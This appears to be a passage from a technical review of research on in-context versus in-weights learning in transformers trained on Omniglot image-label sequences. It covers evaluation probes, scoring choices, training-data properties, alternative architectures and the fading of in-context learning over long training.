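| Training | Y 24, X 23, A 0, X 23, Y 24, B 1, Y 24, X 23 | X | 23 |
| ICL probe | Y 1, X 0, X 0, Y 1, Y 1, X 0, Y 1, X 0 | X | 0 |
| IWL probe | D 3, Y 24, A 0, H 7, C 2, E 4, F 5, B 1 | X | 23 |
| Label-copy probe | D 3, Y 24, A 0, H 7, C 2, E 4, F 5, B 23 | X | 23 |
| Flip probe | Y 23, X 24, X 24, Y 23, Y 23, X 24, Y 23, X 24 | X | 24 from the context, 23 from the weights |

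**The ICL probe** is a 2-way 4-shot test that reassigns the labels 0 and 1 at random in every sequence. Chan and colleagues normally run it on held-out classes.

**The IWL probe** keeps the training labels but leaves the query's class out of the context. The eight context images each come from a different class, and the correct label doesn't appear in the sequence.

**The label-copy probe** is the IWL probe with one context label, chosen at random, replaced by the correct answer. In the table, B is labeled 23 instead of 1. The context still has no example of X, so it gives no evidence that X is 23, but 23 is now one of the eight candidate labels in the context. Singh and colleagues introduced this probe because transformers tend to repeat labels they have just seen, and because the correct label was always somewhere in the context in their training data.

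**The flip probe** swaps the training labels of two classes in the context, so in-context learning and in-weights learning give different answers. The usual score is the share of sequences in which the model follows the context. A score of 100% means it always does, and 0% means it always predicts the label it learned in training.

Papers use different names for these tests. Singh and colleagues called the label-copy probe "IWL-copy-available" in 2023 and the "CIWL evaluator" in 2025. In Google DeepMind's released code, the sequence names begin with "fewshot" for the ICL probe and "no_support" for the IWL probe.

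In the flip probe, the model has to use the label given in the context instead of one it may have learned over millions of steps. A model could therefore easily pass the ICL probe on held-out classes but fail the flip probe.

### What each strategy would score

The label-copy probe is meant to detect the hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). Singh and colleagues defined CIWL in 2025 as a strategy that beats chance on the label-copy probe but not on the IWL probe. If a model using CIWL learned in training that X has label 23, it answers a query of X with 23 when that label is in the context, and otherwise with one of the wrong labels in the context.

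CIWL doesn't fit neatly into the formal split between $g$ and $h$. It can't be a pure in-weights predictor, since it depends on the context. The general definition of an in-context predictor covers CIWL, because it lets the weighting of the context labels depend on anything in the sequence, and CIWL gives all the weight to whichever label is stored for the query. The simpler version that Chan, Chen and colleagues analyse in detail excludes CIWL, because it bases the weighting only on how alike the images are.

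The next table gives the expected scores, in percent, for a model that perfectly follows each of five strategies. The scores assume that there are 1,600 training classes and that a pure ICL model picks a context label at random when its context contains no match. The second line of each heading shows which answers count.

| Strategy | ICL probe<br>(0 or 1) | IWL probe<br>(all labels) | Label-copy, 8 pairs<br>(all labels) | Label-copy, 2 pairs<br>(labels in context) | Flip probe<br>(labels in context) |
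|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure ICL | 100 | 0 | 12.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Pure IWL | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CIWL | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Copying a random context label | 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Guessing | 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 50 | 50 |

The label-copy probe has two columns because the 2025 study used two context pairs instead of eight and counted only the two labels in the context as possible answers.

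Every probe leaves some strategies tied, or so close that no realistic test could tell them apart:

| Probe | Strategies it can't separate |
|---|---|
| ICL | Pure IWL, CIWL, copying and guessing |
| IWL | Pure ICL, CIWL, copying and guessing |
| Label-copy, 8 pairs | Pure IWL and CIWL; pure ICL and copying |
| Label-copy, 2 pairs | Pure IWL and CIWL; pure ICL, copying and guessing |
| Flip | Pure IWL and CIWL; copying and guessing |

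The ICL probe detects only ICL. A model that has memorised every character and one that has learned nothing can both score 50% on it. Similarly, a low score on the IWL probe doesn't distinguish a model that relies on ICL from one that has learned nothing. Many experiments report only these two probes. A CIWL model fails both, so it would look like a model that hadn't learned the task, even though it gets every bursty training sequence right.

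Only the IWL probe separates CIWL from pure IWL, because it is the only probe that leaves the correct label out of the context. Identifying CIWL requires both a high score on the label-copy probe and a low score on the IWL probe. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reported a network that scored 98.7% on the label-copy probe and 0.08% on the IWL probe.

Real models are rarely this pure, and a mixture can produce the same score as a different strategy. Suppose that on the flip probe a model follows the context in a share $w$ of sequences, follows its weights in a share $v$, and otherwise chooses at random between the two labels. Its score is

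$$w + \frac{1 - w - v}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w - v}{2}$$

The flip probe therefore measures only the difference between the two shares. A score of 50% could come from a model that follows each source half the time or from one that uses neither. In 2025 Singh and colleagues interpreted 50% as an even balance between ICL and CIWL. They could rule out random choice because the same network was above chance on both the ICL and label-copy probes at that point.

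### Two ways to count a correct answer

A model trained on 1,600 classes produces 1,600 scores on every test, one for each label. The experimenter has to decide whether to take the highest-scoring label overall or the highest-scoring one among the labels in the context.

For the ICL probe, Chan and colleagues compare only the model's outputs for labels 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2. They do this so that chance stays the same however many classes the model trained on, and so that a model can't beat it by picking one of the context labels at random. If all outputs counted, chance would be about 1/1,600, or 0.06%, and a model that copied either context label at random would score 50%, far above chance, without matching anything.

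The IWL probe has to consider all of the model's outputs, because the correct label isn't in the context. Chance is about 1/1,600 in most Omniglot studies, 1/1,623 in Kapl and colleagues' study (which keeps an output for every character), and 1/12,800 with the rotated and flipped characters. Scores on the two probes therefore can't be compared directly. An accuracy of 10% would be far below chance on the ICL probe but about 160 times chance on the IWL probe with 1,600 classes.

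Counting only the context labels can also hide how often a model answers with either of them. Chan and colleagues trained some models on a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare. The frequency of the class at rank $x$ is proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$, where the exponent $\alpha$ (not the mixing weight above) sets how uneven the distribution is. At an exponent of 1, the models did very well on the ICL probe when they had to choose between 0 and 1. When all outputs counted, they were still significantly above chance but did relatively worse. Chan and colleagues traced the difference to these models answering with a context label less often than other models did.

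The two scores can differ. If $r$ is the share of sequences in which the model's top answer is one of the two context labels, and $a$ is its accuracy on those sequences, then its score over all outputs is $ra$. With made-up values of 95% for $a$ and 40% for $r$, that score is 38%. The model can match the query to the right one of the two labels, but in 60% of sequences its top answer is some other label.

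Chan and colleagues conclude that such a model can process a sequence in both ways while being unsure which result to output. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but

 it matters a good deal which score a paper reports. The two-choice score shows what the model can do with the context. The score over all outputs shows what it actually does when nobody narrows the options.

The same issue affects the label-copy probe. In 2025 Singh and colleagues switched off every attention head in a trained network, so that no information from the context could reach the answer. The network still scored the correct label above the other context label 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which is a faint trace of pure IWL. If the correct label beats a random one 62.5% of the time, then on average about 4,800 of the other 12,799 labels score higher than it. The trace is therefore almost invisible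 when all outputs count, but clear when only the two context labels are compared.

### What a low IWL score can hide

When p(bursty) is 1, every training query has a match in its context. The IWL probe has no such match, so the model has never trained on sequences of that form, and a low score may understate what its weights contain. In 2023 Singh and colleagues noted that their models' IWL scores rose very slowly even though the models got 100% of training sequences right, and they attributed this to the mismatch. Non-bursty sequences have the same form as the IWL probe, and scores on the probe are much higher when training includes some of them.

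Those higher scores have two possible causes, because non-bursty sequences force the model to store more labels and also give it practice at answering when the context doesn't help. The IWL probe alone can't separate these effects. The label-copy probe helps because the correct label is in the context, as it always is in training. In experiments with a frozen, pretrained encoder, Singh and colleagues found that label-copy scores began to rise earlier than IWL scores, so the networks had stored something useful before the IWL probe could detect it.

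A model trained this way would plausibly also store less than the IWL probe requires, because nothing in training pushes the correct label to the top of the full list of 1,600. A bursty context contains at most four different labels, so the model only has to rank the query's label above three others and can ignore the remaining 1,596. With two context pairs, it only has to rank it above one other.

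A low score on the IWL probe is unlikely to be due to lack of capacity, because Singh and colleagues also trained models only on IWL-type sequences, and these models learned the labels. Researchers can train on any of the probes in this way to check whether a model could learn a strategy if it had no alternative.

The choice of queries also affects the score when some classes are more common than others. With 1,600 classes and a Zipf exponent of 2, the ten most common classes make up about 94% of the data. A model that has memorised only those ten labels scores 94% if the queries follow the training frequencies and 0.6% if every class is equally likely. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the ten most common classes separately from the rest.

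### The labels 0 and 1 are not blank

The labels in the ICL probe also occur in training, and in the Zipfian experiments they belong to the two most common classes. Chan and colleagues point out that this should, if anything, make the test harder, because the model has to overcome what it has learned about those labels.

A preference for one label can't raise accuracy above chance, since each label is correct half the time, but it can lower the accuracy of a model that uses the context. Suppose that without the context, a model's score for 0 exceeds its score for 1 by $b$, and that the context shifts the difference by $m$ towards the correct label. If $m$ is larger than $|b|$, the model is always right. If $m$ is smaller, the model gives the same answer every time and its accuracy is exactly 50%, even though the context affects its scores.

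The effect seems small, at least when all classes are equally common. Singh and colleagues tried other pairs of labels in 2023, such as 15 and 20, and found little difference. This is weaker evidence for the Zipfian models, where 0 and 1 are far more frequent than most labels. Averaging the difference between the two scores over both label assignments would cancel $b$ and leave $m$.

### Comparing scores across designs

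The designs differ in ways that affect the scores:

| Study | Context pairs | Exemplars of the query's class in a bursty context | p(bursty) | ICL probe | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2022 | 8 | 3 | Varied, often 0.9 | 2-way 4-shot | 12 layers |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2-way 4-shot | 12 layers by default |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2-way 1-shot | 2 layers, attention only |
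| Kapl and colleagues | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2-way 4-shot | 4 or 12 layers, some reused |
| Bratulić and colleagues | 8 | 3 or 1 | 0.9 | 4-way 2-shot and 2-way 4-shot | GPT-2 type |

Bratulić and colleagues report the 4-way 2-shot test as their main result because it is harder. The labels run from 0 to 3, so chance is 1/4 if only those four count. One way to put such a score on the same footing as a 2-way score is to suppose that the model finds the match in a share $w$ of sequences and guesses in the rest. With $N$ classes, its score is

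$$w + \frac{1-w}{N}$$

A model with $w = 0.6$ would score 70% on the 4-way test and 80% on the 2-way test. The correction is partial because the 4-way test also has more images from the wrong classes to confuse with the query and half as many from the right class to match it to.

Using only two context pairs also simplifies the task. The query's class and the other class each appear once, so no distractor is needed, and a model that only learns to repeat a context label is right half the time. Singh and colleagues chose the short context because it makes the network easier to analyze. But the results can depend on details that hardly matter in larger models. Their two-layer network developed ICL only when it learned its own position markers, and not with the standard fixed sine waves, although the 12-layer models learn ICL with those. A failure to find ICL in one of these small networks may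 therefore reflect the architecture, even when the same training sequences would have encouraged ICL in a larger one.

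## Which properties of the training data favour context or weights

Chan and colleagues wanted to know which features of natural text encourage in-context learning, so they varied one property of the Omniglot sequences at a time and ran the ICL and IWL probes on the trained models.

| Property varied | Settings | Held fixed | ICL probe | IWL probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bursty sequences | p(bursty) | All classes equally common | Rises | Falls |
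| Number of classes | 100 to 1,600, then 12,800 | p(bursty) = 0.9 | Rises | Falls |
| Labels per class | One or several | p(bursty) = 0.9 | Rises | Not reported |
| Variation within a class | One image, one image with added noise, all 20 drawings | All classes equally common | Tends to rise | Falls |
| Inequality of class frequencies | Zipf exponent, from 0 upwards | 12,800 classes, p(bursty) = 0.9 | Falls | Rises for the ten most common classes, then drops at exponent 3 |

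### Bursty sequences

Raising p(bursty) increased the model's in-context learning and reduced its in-weights learning. When p(bursty) = 0, the model gains almost nothing from copying. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) later repeated the experiment with 13 kinds of network in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, and none rose above chance when p(bursty) = 0.

The result at p(bursty) = 0.9 is harder to explain. If the model's choice of strategy depended only on the lowest achievable loss, it should rely on in-weights learning at every setting below 1.

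Models probably favour the context here because they learn to use it faster than they memorise labels. Matching drawings that look alike is a single skill that works for all 1,600 classes, whereas labels have to be memorised class by class. Once a model can copy the answer from the context in 90% of sequences, training on those sequences does little more to make it memorise labels. Chan and colleagues also saw some models rely on the context early in training but less later, which is consistent with a strategy that is quick to learn but not the best in the end.

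### More classes

Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 raised in-context learning scores and lowered in-weights learning scores, and increasing it to 12,800 continued both trends.

This can't be because memorising becomes less useful overall, since the penalty for not memorising grows with the number of classes. The lowest average loss a model can reach from the context alone rises from 0.46 with 100 classes to about 0.74 with 1,600 and 0.95 with 12,800.

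Memorising takes longer when there are more classes. With 1,600 classes, each class appears one-sixteenth as often as with 100. Chan and colleagues found that this explains only part of the effect, because the model with 1,600 classes was still well behind on the in-weights learning probe after the same number of exposures to each class.

The effect of increasing the number of classes to 12,800 is harder to interpret than the other increases because rotating and mirroring symmetric characters gives the same shape several labels, which itself favours in-context learning. The comparison between 100 and 1,600 classes doesn't have this problem. Bratulić and colleagues, who work mainly with photographs, see increasing the number of classes as one way of making the task harder.

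### Several labels and several drawings

In natural language, a word such as "bank" has more than one meaning but usually keeps the same one within a passage. Chan and colleagues imitated this by giving each class several possible labels. For each sequence, they picked one of a class's labels at random and used it throughout. The more labels each class had, the better the models did on the ICL probe.

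Giving each class several labels changes the incentive to use context, as few-shot meta-training does. If a class has $m$ equally likely labels, a model that ignores the context can't get its loss below $\log m$, which is 2.08 for eight labels. A bursty context shows which label is in use, so a model that uses it can get a lower loss.

Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that in-context learning tended to be stronger when the images within a class varied more, even though matching is easiest with a single image. In the simplest condition, each class consisted of one image, so a matching context image was an exact copy of the query. In the intermediate conditions, they added fresh random noise to the pixels each time the image appeared. In the hardest, they used all 20 drawings in each class.

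Variation makes both strategies harder, especially memorising. With 1,600 classes, a model has 1,600 pictures to learn in the simplest condition and 32,000 when it sees all 20 drawings of each character. A model trained on all the drawings may rely strongly on the context and still fail to match two people's versions of a character, so its ICL score reflects both how much it relies on the context and how well it recognises characters.

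### A few common classes and many rare ones

In all these experiments, every class was equally common, and no model kept both abilities at a high level. Large language models clearly have both. Chan and colleagues suspected that this was because some words are very common and most are rare, so they drew the classes from a Zipf distribution, which gives the class at rank $x$ the probability

$$p(x) = \frac{x^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k^{-\alpha}}$$

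with $N$ = 12,800 classes. Natural languages have an exponent of about 1.

At exponent 0, where all classes are equally common, the models learned in context and showed no in-weights learning. As the exponent rose, ICL scores fell and IWL scores on the ten most common classes rose. At exponent 1, both were high in the same model, although the ICL score counts only the labels 0 and 1 as possible answers. These scores are averages over the last 100,000 of 500,000 steps, from three runs per exponent.

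The formula shows how an exponent of 1 could support both in-context and in-weights learning. The most common class makes up about 10% of the data and the top ten about 29%, so the model has plenty of chances to memorise them. About 90% of classes are rarer than they would be in an equal distribution, but together they still supply 23% of the data, and for them copying the label from context is the quicker strategy. At exponent 3, the three most common classes make up 97% of the data, so most of the top ten are rare, which explains why the IWL score for that group drops again.

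In-weights learning at exponent 1 was limited to common classes. Chan and colleagues tested the 12,790 classes outside the ten most common as one group, and the models scored at chance for every exponent. However, this test is not very sensitive to learning of classes just below the top ten, because a model that has memorised the next 90 classes would score only 0.7% if queries are spread evenly over the group.

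Chan and colleagues note that the best exponent may depend on the training regime, so its match with natural language could be a coincidence. Their probes also do not show what happens when in-context and in-weights learning conflict. A model might copy an unfamiliar character's label from the context but still give a common character the label it learned in training, even when the context shows a different one.

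### When the context is the better guide

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, by Chan, Chen and colleagues, offers a theory of that choice. Their simplified model combines a predictor $g$, which stores labels in the weights, with a predictor $h$, which copies from the context. For each input, the ideal rule is to use whichever has the lower expected loss on new data:

$$\text{use the weights if } \; \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(x), y)] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(\tilde{x}), y)]$$

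Here $x$ is the query, $\tilde{x}$ is the query with its context, $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss. The rule can favour the weights for one class and the context for another.

The weights improve with experience. One way to learn from repeated examples, which Chan, Chen and colleagues use in their analysis, is to count how often each label has followed an image and add one half to every count. After $n$ examples that all have the same label, this rule gives that label the probability

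$$\frac{n + 1/2}{n + C/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of possible labels. After 100 examples, the loss is about 0.40 with 100 labels and 2.19 with 1,600. This may be part of the reason why Chan and colleagues found slower memorising with more classes even after equal exposure, since a longer list of labels leaves more wrong answers to rule out.

The context predictor's loss depends on what is in the context, not on how often the class has appeared before. If the context has no match, the loss is high. If it has a match but $k$ of its $L$ labels are irrelevant, the loss in their model is at least

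$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k + (L-k)e^{2\sqrt{B}}} + \epsilon(C-1)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small probability that the predictor reserves for every label, and $B$ limits how sharply it can favour similar images. This floor stays in place however long training lasts. When labels are consistent, the weights have no such floor, so they overtake the context once a class has appeared often enough.

Suppose copying has a loss of 0.1. Under the counting rule, using the weights gives a lower loss than copying after about 470 examples of a class when there are 100 labels, and after about 7,600 when there are 1,600. If the classes are equally common, each one also appears one-sixteenth as often with 1,600 classes as with 100, so the change comes roughly 260 times later. A real network can share what it learns between classes, so these numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but they show why having many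 rare classes can keep a model reliant on the context for so long.

A model's expected loss on new data isn't known during training. Chan, Chen and colleagues prove that the model can still learn to choose well between its in-context and in-weights predictors, because each new training sequence tests both. Common gradient-based methods gradually shift the choice towards whichever predictor has the lower total loss so far. The proof applies to their simplified model, which learns the two predictors separately, and it doesn't show how hard it is for a transformer to learn copying.

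Random labels give a neat example of when context deserves trust. Suppose a character has its main label with probability $1-p$ and another label with probability $p$, where $p$ is below one half. A model that always answers with the main label is wrong with probability $p$. If the context and the query share the same random label, copying is always right. But if each label is drawn independently, copying is right only when the two happen to agree, so its error is

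$$2p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.1$, independent label errors favour the weights, because the error rate is 18% when using the context and 10% when using the weights. In the experiment with several labels per class, more randomness favoured the context because each class kept its label throughout a sequence.

### Frequent and rare characters in the same model

To test the theory, Chan, Chen and colleagues made 20 Omniglot characters frequent and the other 1,603 rare. The frequent characters supplied 90% of the queries. Each context had two image-label pairs and included the query's class 90% of the time. The model was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and an image encoder.

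The test moved each label in the context one place along within its group. For example, a rare character labelled 500 in training might be labelled 501 in the context. A model that followed the context would answer 501, and one that relied on its weights would answer 500. The test is close to a flip probe and measures what the model does with characters it has already seen.

The experiments varied the number of different training sequences and kept training at 100,000 steps. The table shows roughly how often each character would be the query in one pass through the data.

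| Training sequences | Per frequent character | Per rare character |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 450 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 4,500 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 45,000 | 62 |

With the smallest dataset, the model followed the context for rare characters. It could hardly have relied on its weights for many of them, because more than half would never have been the query. As the dataset grew, it relied more on its weights. It never learned to follow the context for frequent characters, even with noise added to the images.

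The same order appeared within single training runs. In-context learning developed for rare characters and later faded, while the model quickly memorised the frequent ones. At 32 sequences per step, a frequent character is the query 200 times within about the first 140 steps, while a rare one takes the full 100,000 steps to reach that count. In-context learning on frequent characters may not have had time to develop.

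This helps answer the question the Zipf experiment left open. A single model can use its weights for some characters and the context for others, as the theory predicts, so a model with both abilities won't necessarily follow the context whenever there is a match.

With very noisy images, the main model lost its in-context learning as the dataset grew, which went against the theory. A comparison model trained only on sequences without a match never had a lower error than one trained only on sequences with a match, so the main model should have kept using the context. Chan, Chen and colleagues call this their most surprising case.

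The comparison models also didn't fully separate copying from recall. The model whose training sequences always contained a match did equally well on frequent characters whether or not the test sequence contained one, so it had apparently memorised them. Its error therefore doesn't measure how well copying could have worked. The theory also makes no prediction when copying and recall are equally good, as they can be when every training sequence is bursty.

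### Unreliable contexts and changing labels

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, 2025) directly varied the quality of both sources of information, the context and the weights. They borrowed the idea from biology, where evolution works well in stable conditions, but changing conditions favour flexible responses within a lifetime if there are reliable cues to respond to.

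They gave each of Omniglot's 1,623 characters a hidden label, 0 or 1. A context had two labelled images, one of which always matched the query's class, and the model had to predict the query's current hidden label. Two settings controlled the task:

- Cue reliability, $\rho$, is the probability that a label in the context is correct. At 1 the context is always right, and at 0.5 its labels carry no information.
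- Stability, $\alpha$, determines how long hidden labels last. Each label stays the same from one training step to the next with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$. At 1 the labels never change, and at 0 a coin toss decides each label at every step.

They trained a four-layer transformer for 50,000 steps at each of 132 combinations, with three runs each. To see which source it preferred, they gave it contexts labelled by a new random assignment, independent of the current hidden labels. They then calculated the model's average loss against the context's answer, $E_{\text{ICL}}$, and against the current hidden label, $E_{\text{IWL}}$. The preference score is

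$$S_{\text{ICL}} = \frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}} + E_{\text{IWL}}}$$

A score near 1 means the model follows the context, and a score near 0 means it follows its weights. A model that has learned nothing and gives each label a probability of one half scores 0.5. So, as with the flip probe, a middling score doesn't necessarily mean a model uses both sources.

The models relied more on context when cues were reliable and more on their weights when labels were stable. When label stability ($\alpha$) was below 0.95, their reliance on each depended mainly on cue reliability. It shifted sharply towards the weights only as $\alpha$ approached 1.

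The training schedule can explain much of this. With 128 queries per step, each character is the query about once every 13 steps. After $n$ steps, a hidden label is the same as before with probability

$$\frac{1+\alpha^n}{2}$$

After 13 steps, a character's last label is still correct 53% of the time for $\alpha = 0.8$, 76% for 0.95 and 94% for 0.99. At $\alpha = 0.8$, a context that is right 60% of the time is therefore a better guide than even a perfect memory of the last label. The weights become competitive only when labels last much longer than the gap between a character's appearances.

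When the labels never changed and the context was always right, the models could answer perfectly from either the context or their weights, but they still relied much more on the context. Ku and colleagues suggest that this is because using the context is easier to learn on Omniglot and continuing to use it has little downside for the model.

They measured ease of learning by adding up the loss over the whole of training:

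$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x_t; \theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the weights before the model trains on example $t$. A strategy that the model picks up quickly has a low total. For the context strategy, they used constantly changing labels and perfect cues, and for the weights strategy, fixed labels and useless cues. The total was much lower for the context strategy. On a separate task, predicting points on a sine wave, the weights strategy was cheaper, and there the models relied on their weights first.

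They then made memorising easier by reducing the number of characters to 100, with $\alpha = 0.999$ and $\rho = 0.95$. The model now relied on its weights at first, with a preference score below 0.2. This agrees with the earlier result that fewer classes favour the weights. In the original experiment, the number of labels grew with the number of classes, but here there were always two labels, so the number of characters matters even when the labels stay the same.

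The model with 100 characters later switched to using the context, which is puzzling. Each character was the query more than once per step on average, so up-to-date weights could have been right over 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the context. The learning rate may be responsible, because it fell during training and would have made the weights slower to follow changes in the labels. At $\alpha = 0.999$, a label has a 32% chance of being different after 1,000 steps. If the learning rate did cause the switch, the sharp shift near $\alpha = 1$ may also depend partly on the schedule. A run with a constant learning rate would help test this.

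### Recurrent networks and other architectures

Chan and colleagues also tested whether the right training data is enough to produce in-context learning, regardless of the network's architecture. They replaced the transformer with two recurrent networks, a simple RNN and an LSTM, which has extra controls over what it keeps and discards. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in a state of fixed size. It must store all the images and labels it might need before it reaches the query, whereas a transformer can look back at each of them.

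Each type of network was trained with two and with 12 layers, using 1,600 classes and p(bursty) = 0.9. Fifteen random choices of learning rate and warm-up length for each type and depth gave 90 runs, 60 of them with recurrent networks. None of the recurrent networks rose above chance on the ICL probe. The transformers matched or slightly outperformed them on the IWL probe, so a stronger tendency to memorise does not explain the recurrent networks' failure.

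Lee and colleagues disagree about what recurrent networks can do. They trained 1,512 models on the same kind of Omniglot sequences. In their best runs, in-context learning appeared in every architecture except one simple convolutional network, which processes earlier items the same way whatever they contain. The table shows some of these best runs at p(bursty) = 0.9, the setting Chan and colleagues used.

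| Network | Highest ICL score at the recorded steps | Step | Score at 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 68% | 30,000 | 53% |
| LSTM | 67% | 30,000 | 48% |
| GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 82% | 30,000 | 57% |
| GPT-2-style transformer | 94% | 30,000 | 70% |
| Llama-2-style transformer | 95% | 40,000 | 90% |

The recurrent networks' highest scores didn't last, but picking the best of many runs doesn't inflate scores enough to explain them. When no training sequences were bursty, the best runs stayed between roughly 46% and 54%, well below those scores.

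Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. Chan and colleagues kept the recurrent networks about as wide as the transformer, while Lee and colleagues also trained wider ones to make up for having fewer weights. A wider network has a larger state, which should make it easier to hold eight images and their labels. Lee and colleagues also used different depths and learning rates, and trained each combination three times from different random starting points. Chan and colleagues trained each combination once and did not test a GRU, which was the best of the recurrent networks. Most of Lee and colleagues' recurrent networks failed too, and they attributed the successes to lucky settings, so Chan and colleagues could easily have seen no successes in 60 runs.

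Chan, Chen and colleagues also found in-context learning in a one-layer GRU, using artificial vectors instead of drawings. It appeared and faded in much the same way as in their transformer. Each context had only one image-label pair, so the GRU had far less to store.

In-context learning doesn't seem to require attention. At p(bursty) = 0.9, it developed consistently in Mamba, H3, RWKV and Hyena, four newer designs that replace standard attention with ways of carrying information forward that take less computation. At 0.5, Hyena and the Llama-2-style transformer already relied much more on the context than on their weights, but the GPT-2-style transformer did not. Lee and colleagues suspect that the two transformers differed because they represent positions in the sequence differently.

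An architecture can be good at in-context learning but rarely use it when it can also memorise. RetNet, another alternative to attention, was among the best networks on tasks that required in-context learning. On the Omniglot sequences, where memorising was also possible, in-context learning appeared in only 2 of its 108 runs. Lee and colleagues conclude that such networks favour memorising, since the networks got nearly all the training sequences right. But the study ran only the ICL probe, which can't distinguish pure memorising from context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

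## How the balance changes over long training

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning (ICL) reached its peak. In 2023 Singh and colleagues trained the same 12-layer model for up to 50 million steps, with 1,600 classes and only bursty sequences. After ICL peaked, accuracy on the ICL probe slowly fell, while accuracy on the in-weights learning (IWL) probe gradually rose. Singh and colleagues call this loss of ICL "transience" and saw it in both of their runs.

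ICL faded without any sign in the training loss, which kept falling while the model got every training sequence right. Loss can fall even at 100% accuracy because it depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If that probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss drops from about 0.01 to 0.001.

Chan and colleagues saw ICL fade, but this is easier to explain because some of their training sequences had no match to copy from. Fading is more surprising when every sequence has a match and copying can solve the whole task. Burstier training data gave ICL a higher peak and a slower decline, so in short runs ICL looked most stable where it was strongest.

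### Few repeated sequences, many repeated drawings

Singh and colleagues say that all their runs last less than one epoch, or one full pass through the training data. This is true if the data are counted as sequences, because their longest runs use 1.6 billion sequences (the paper gives 640 million, apparently an arithmetic slip), less than a billionth of a billionth of the possible ones.

A model that memorises labels needs to see the same drawings or characters repeatedly, but not the same sequences. There are only 32,000 pairs of drawings and labels, and at 32 queries per step, the model sees 32,000 queries every 1,000 steps. Over 50 million steps, each drawing is the query about 50,000 times and appears in the context another 400,000 times. Each character is the query a million times.

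If an epoch is one pass through the drawings, these runs therefore last about 50,000 epochs, and even the 500,000-step runs last about 500. ICL fades after the model has seen the same drawings many times, which is easy to miss when the training is described as "less than one epoch".

### What delays the decline

Singh and colleagues varied the model and the data to see what affects the peak and the decline.

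| Change | Peak of ICL | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About as steep |
| Wider model | Higher | Gentler |
| More classes | Higher | Gentler |
| 10, 15, then 20 drawings per class | Higher | Steeper |
| 160 images per class instead of 20 | Lower | Steeper |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | Much later | Gentle |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | ICL never appears | None |

Adding layers didn't help, and an 18-layer model had a lower ICL peak than the 12-layer one. Among the changes tested with equally common classes, adding more classes helped the most. To compare the effect of more classes with that of more drawings per class, Singh and colleagues made two training sets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images each and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. ICL was stronger and lasted longer with the first set. Each image appears equally often in both sets,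 but each class appears eight times as often in the second, which gives the model more practice at each label.

The comparison isn't quite clean, because two differences between the sets would favour ICL in the one with more classes. Both sets presumably use the same rotated and mirrored drawings. Symmetric characters have several labels in the set with 12,800 classes, whereas each character has only one in the set with 160 images per class. But in that second set, the model may have to match an upright character to one lying on its side.

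In earlier runs of 500,000 steps, a single model could do both in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning when the Zipf exponent was 1. In longer runs, that exponent delayed the peak in ICL and slowed its decline, but Singh and colleagues concluded that it only postpones the loss of ICL. Having both abilities may therefore be a stage that the model passes through, although it can be a long one.

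### Penalising large weights

L2 regularisation had the strongest effect. It adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

where the $w_i$ are the model's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Singh and colleagues increased $\lambda$, the decline in ICL became gentler and then disappeared, at least within the length of their runs. IWL became the temporary strategy instead, rising a little and then fading.

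With $\lambda$ above 0.0001, ICL faded again, but this time IWL didn't replace it, probably because the penalty was too strong for the model to maintain either strategy. Even at the best settings, where regularisation preserved ICL, the model had little or no IWL.

Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights overall than in-weights learning. This is plausible because a model that memorises must store something for every label.

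### Do the two strategies compete for space?

ICL could fade simply because IWL eventually gives a slightly lower loss, or because the two strategies compete for limited space inside the model. Singh and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing the model's width, the number of values it carries at each position in the sequence. Wider models kept ICL for longer, as expected if space is limited.

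Wider models lost ICL more slowly, but they might just be better at ICL. A control experiment tested this by training models on data that only one strategy could solve. Greater width consistently improved IWL but not ICL. If ICL faded only because IWL became good enough to replace it, wider models should therefore have lost ICL sooner. Their slower loss of ICL suggests that the two strategies compete for capacity in the model.

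In a second test, Singh and colleagues applied weight decay, the penalty on large weights, to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but it lasted longer when they penalised the image encoder or the MLP layers, which process each position separately. Earlier researchers had found facts stored in the MLP layers of language models, so the penalty probably made memorising harder.

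This test is weaker evidence of competition for space, because making memorising harder would preserve ICL under either explanation. The result for the encoder is also hard to interpret, because the encoder helps both to recognise a character and to match two drawings of it.

### Why copying might end up slightly worse

Copying also gets every training sequence right, so competition doesn't explain why IWL wins. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying has a slightly higher loss. Attention spreads its weight over the whole context, so some of it always goes to the wrong labels, while a label stored in the weights doesn't depend on which drawings are in the context.

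The simple copying model from the section on training sequences gives a rough idea of how much loss can remain at 100% accuracy. If matching images score 5 points higher than the others, the loss is about 0.011. If one query in 20 is an unusual drawing for which the difference is only 2, the model still ranks the right label first every time, but its average loss nearly doubles, to 0.021. Memorising the labels of those drawings is one way to reduce that loss.

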